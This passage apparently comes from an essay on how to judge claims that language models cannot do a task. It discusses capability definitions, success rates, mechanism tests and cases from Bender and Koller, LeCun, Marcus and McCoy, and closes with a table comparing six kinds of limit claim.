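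Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if, under some conditions, such as a certain style of prompt, it reliably succeeds when it attempts X. They count it as attempting X when that is the best explanation of its output. A model is attempting a sum if its answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording. If someone types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model will give the right answer, but it isn't adding, because it would also output 57 for 24 + 34.

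On this definition, a model can do a task if at least one suitable set of conditions exists, and cannot if none does. A critic who has tried three prompts has evidence only about those three. Proofs and evidence about mechanisms are valuable because they can cover prompts that nobody has tried. The definition also makes it easy for defenders to excuse a failure by saying that the model wasn't attempting the task, so Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to decide in advance how they will recognize an attempt.

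### A task, a kind of system and a success rate

The five-cup limit is a precise claim about a task and a type of system. The task is to give the final order of the cups after any number of shuffles, and the systems are transformers with a fixed number of layers that have to answer at once. By contrast, when Marcus wrote that no amount of data would give models a true understanding of multiplication, he didn't say what a model without that understanding would get wrong. His complaint about a 70 percent success rate was more useful, because anyone can measure a new model's success rate.

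A critic also needs to say how often a system must succeed and with how much computation. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. It could in principle output any proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by how likely a model is to solve them with a given amount of computation, separating those it almost never solves from those it solves reliably.

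Many disputes are about problems between these extremes. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail if it gets only one, but with 100 independent attempts it will succeed at least once about 87 percent of the time. If a proof checker can pick out the successful attempt, it is wrong to say the model can't solve the problem. But if a patient asks a medical question once, with the same 2 percent chance of a correct answer, it is close enough to the truth to say the model can't answer it.

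### A mechanism that someone could find

Researchers can test whether a model has memorized its answers by looking inside it, as Nanda and colleagues did with their small network for modular addition. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that for a while the network had the general procedure, but its memorized answers interfered and kept its test scores low. A critic who looked only at those scores would have concluded that it had no general procedure.

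Floridi and colleagues' claim that models have a stochastic core is much harder to test. If it means that software picks tokens at random, a user can turn the randomness off, and nobody thinks that this turns imitation into inference. If it means that the model computes probabilities, so does the medical program that Floridi and colleagues accept as inferring the best explanation. Neither reading helps predict which inferences a model will get wrong.

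A model can work differently from a person without failing as a result. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating a model as incompetent just because it works differently from people. Claude doesn't add 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, but this is a limit only if its own method gives wrong answers on other sums.

People can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a model with human competence because it gives human answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticizes claims about Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments, on these grounds. Centaur was trained to match people's behavior, so its success is weak evidence that it works the way they do.

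### Predictions made in advance

Chang and colleagues could identify from the training data which inputs lay outside coverage, and their small models did no better than chance on those inputs. Bender and Koller's argument can't be used to predict which translations a model will get wrong, because they allowed that accurate translation might not require understanding.

Defenders should make predictions too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ). In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models did at least as well as the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, as we would expect if they relied on its familiar order. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. This reply is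 more than an excuse because it implies something testable, that a model that can run code to count should solve the shuffled puzzles.

### What would remove the failure

More training data would not get a transformer past the five-cup limit, but letting it write out its steps would. A limit can be genuine even if it is easy to get around, as long as the critic says what would remove it.

In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen later gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Lakretz and colleagues had found a real failure, but it didn't show that transformers can't handle nested clauses.

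Extra computation can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf discuss Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can run the same layers repeatedly before it answers. One test described someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because something was too big. The model had to identify what was too big. After a few repetitions it favored "jars", and after more it favored "glow sticks", with the same weights and prompt.

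### The same argument applied to people

The argument about arbitrary facts gives the right result when applied to people, since nobody can state a stranger's birthday without having learned it. The argument about too few steps does too, since someone asked to give the result of a thousand shuffles at a glance would fail but could work it out with pen and paper.

Other arguments fail because they would apply to most people too. Most people who tried the soup-and-stove problem got it wrong, so a model's wrong answer doesn't show that it can't reason. A critic can also exclude models by defining reasoning as something that requires biological cells. Millière and Rathkopf object that no experiment could then count for or against the claim that models can't reason. They recommend comparing the algorithms that people and models use, regardless of what the systems are made of.

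### Bears, sticks and three plus five

Some critics have made predictions that later models could contradict. Bender and Koller published two small tests of GPT-2 in 2020, in an appendix to the octopus paper. In one prompt, a man with only some sticks was running from a bear, and a survivalist was about to advise him. None of GPT-2's five completions would have helped. One told him to "punch the bear, and then run faster to the store", and another told him to strap the sticks to his chest. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks but did not know what the prompt meant.

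That conclusion was about GPT-2, though the octopus argument extends it to any system that learns only by predicting text. Current chatbots answer such questions sensibly, for example by advising against running. But they have also had other kinds of training, so their success doesn't directly refute the argument.

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They called the problem "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. The word "current" may have limited this claim to the models of the time, but they also argued that no amount of text would be enough. GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, came out the same year and almost always got two-digit sums right.

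The prompt was also a poor test of GPT-2, because a character in a story might well get the sum wrong. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf describe, compared the probabilities that models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Models often did better on this test than when asked which sentence was correct. A similar test could have shown whether GPT-2 gave "eight" a higher probability than "seven".

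### An object on a pushed table

In a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, imagined putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too. LeCun believed no text explains this, and said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", is "never going to learn about this".

LeCun made a clear claim about a particular task, gave a reason for it, and predicted that a larger model would not help. The claim was not really about pattern matching, since he also said that intelligence may well be "just statistics". But his reason was weak, because a model can learn a fact from text that never states it. In a story, someone might wheel a cart into the dining room and then pour tea from the pot on it. A model will predict the story better if it has inferred that the pot moved with the cart.

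LeCun's example is no longer a reliable test, because the transcript is on the web and contains the answer. Evidence from similar questions counts against him. In *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models*, GPT-4 explains how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, sensibly starting with the book laid flat as a base. Better evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model that outperformed people on Studdiford and Lupyan's problems about everyday causes and effects.

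LeCun later made a broader argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times the data in text that would take 170,000 years to read. He concluded that people get most of their knowledge by observing the world and acting in it. He may be right, but this doesn't identify any question that a text-trained model will get wrong.

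### Marcus on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus wrote that GPT-2 "cannot follow simple sequence of events" and gave examples of its mistakes. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reports that GPT-3 handled the same examples well. GPT-3 was much larger but had nearly the same design and the same training objective, so neither can have made the mistakes unavoidable.

Marcus and Davis (2020) reported major problems with GPT-3 "in every domain of reasoning and comprehension that we tested". Their results can't show how often it failed, because they had designed the questions to be hard, tried them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered reasonably without recording how many. But they were right that GPT-3 was unreliable. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis still found clear errors in 2022, though he called the results "somewhat cherry-picked" and left out about ten correct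 answers to one question.

### The shortcuts BERT used

An earlier skeptical prediction held up better. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. According to Harding and Sharadin, McCoy's team suspected that BERT relied on three shortcuts, including accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise.

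McCoy and colleagues wrote new examples for which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Someone using the word-overlap shortcut would infer "The judge thanked the lawyer" from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer". BERT did worse on these examples, as McCoy's team had predicted. The result applies to BERT on this task, and researchers would have to test later models separately.

### Whether developers trained the failures away

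Developers could have added the critics' published examples to their training data. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) raises a similar suspicion in its title. It discusses Gary Smith's question of whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Four attempts with GPT-3 produced two yeses, one no, and one question about whether Smith had a TV. Because the answers varied so much, a single correct answer later would not show that anyone had intervened.

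Models sometimes memorize tests. Harding and Sharadin cite a study that found GPT-4 had largely memorized a published set of cause-and-effect pairs. Developers also deliberately train models on their failures. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) recommends grouping similar questions, finding the groups where a model is consistently weak, and using them to decide what training data to add. It warns that a single wrong answer is not enough to diagnose a weakness.

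The test is how far the improvement extends beyond the questions used in training. A model that had only memorized a good answer about a bear chasing Robinson might still fail if the bear were replaced with a wolf. But if training on some questions of a certain kind lets a model answer new ones of that kind, it has learned to do the task, much as people learn from corrected mistakes, and anyone who said it couldn't was wrong.

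A critic can still predict that the model will fail on the next unfamiliar kind of problem. This was a good bet for years, but it looks weaker now. Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks were new, so developers could not have trained models on the answers. Claude also had no correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis to learn from before Alpöge, working with Claude, produced one. New questions are better evidence than a few famous prompts because it's harder to rule out that a developer trained a model on the famous ones.

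### Six claims compared

Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioral test can't separate abilities that always lead to the same behavior, such as "genuine" understanding and sensitivity to which words occur together. A critic can avoid this problem by saying what understanding consists of. If understanding Othello means keeping track of the board, for example, researchers can test for it by editing a network's activations. Without such a definition, "no real understanding" is a rhetorical limit, even if it expresses something true about consciousness or meaning.

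| Claim | Task and system | Mechanism | Predicts failures? | What removes the failure | Fair to people? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Inputs outside coverage, for learners that only swap fragments | Substitution of fragments that behaved alike | Yes, for each input | Training examples that connect the fragments | Yes, people can't guess random table entries either | Genuine, but current models can also generalize in other ways |
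| Fixed depth | Five-cup shuffles of any length, for transformers answering in one pass | Too few layers for the number of steps | Yes, for long enough lists | Written steps | Yes, people need time and paper too | Genuine if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| Arbitrary facts | Birthdays missing from the training data, for models that always answer | No evidence to learn from | Yes, as a minimum error rate | A search tool supplies the fact; declining avoids the error | Yes, people can't know them either | Genuine |
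| Cross-lingual recall | Facts learned in one language and needed in another, for the models tested | Separate representations or less certain recall | Partly, with more failures between different scripts | Facts in both languages, or the source text in the prompt | Yes, it blames the training data or recall | A real weakness, but not a fixed limit |
| Altered puzzles | A named puzzle and change, for a named model | Shortcuts, accumulated noise or poor search | Sometimes | Depends on the cause: better notation, voting, tools or a newer model | Often not, since people make similar errors | Genuine for some models and out of date for others |
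| "No real understanding" | None stated | None stated | No | Nothing stated | Depends on the definition | Rhetorical until someone defines it |
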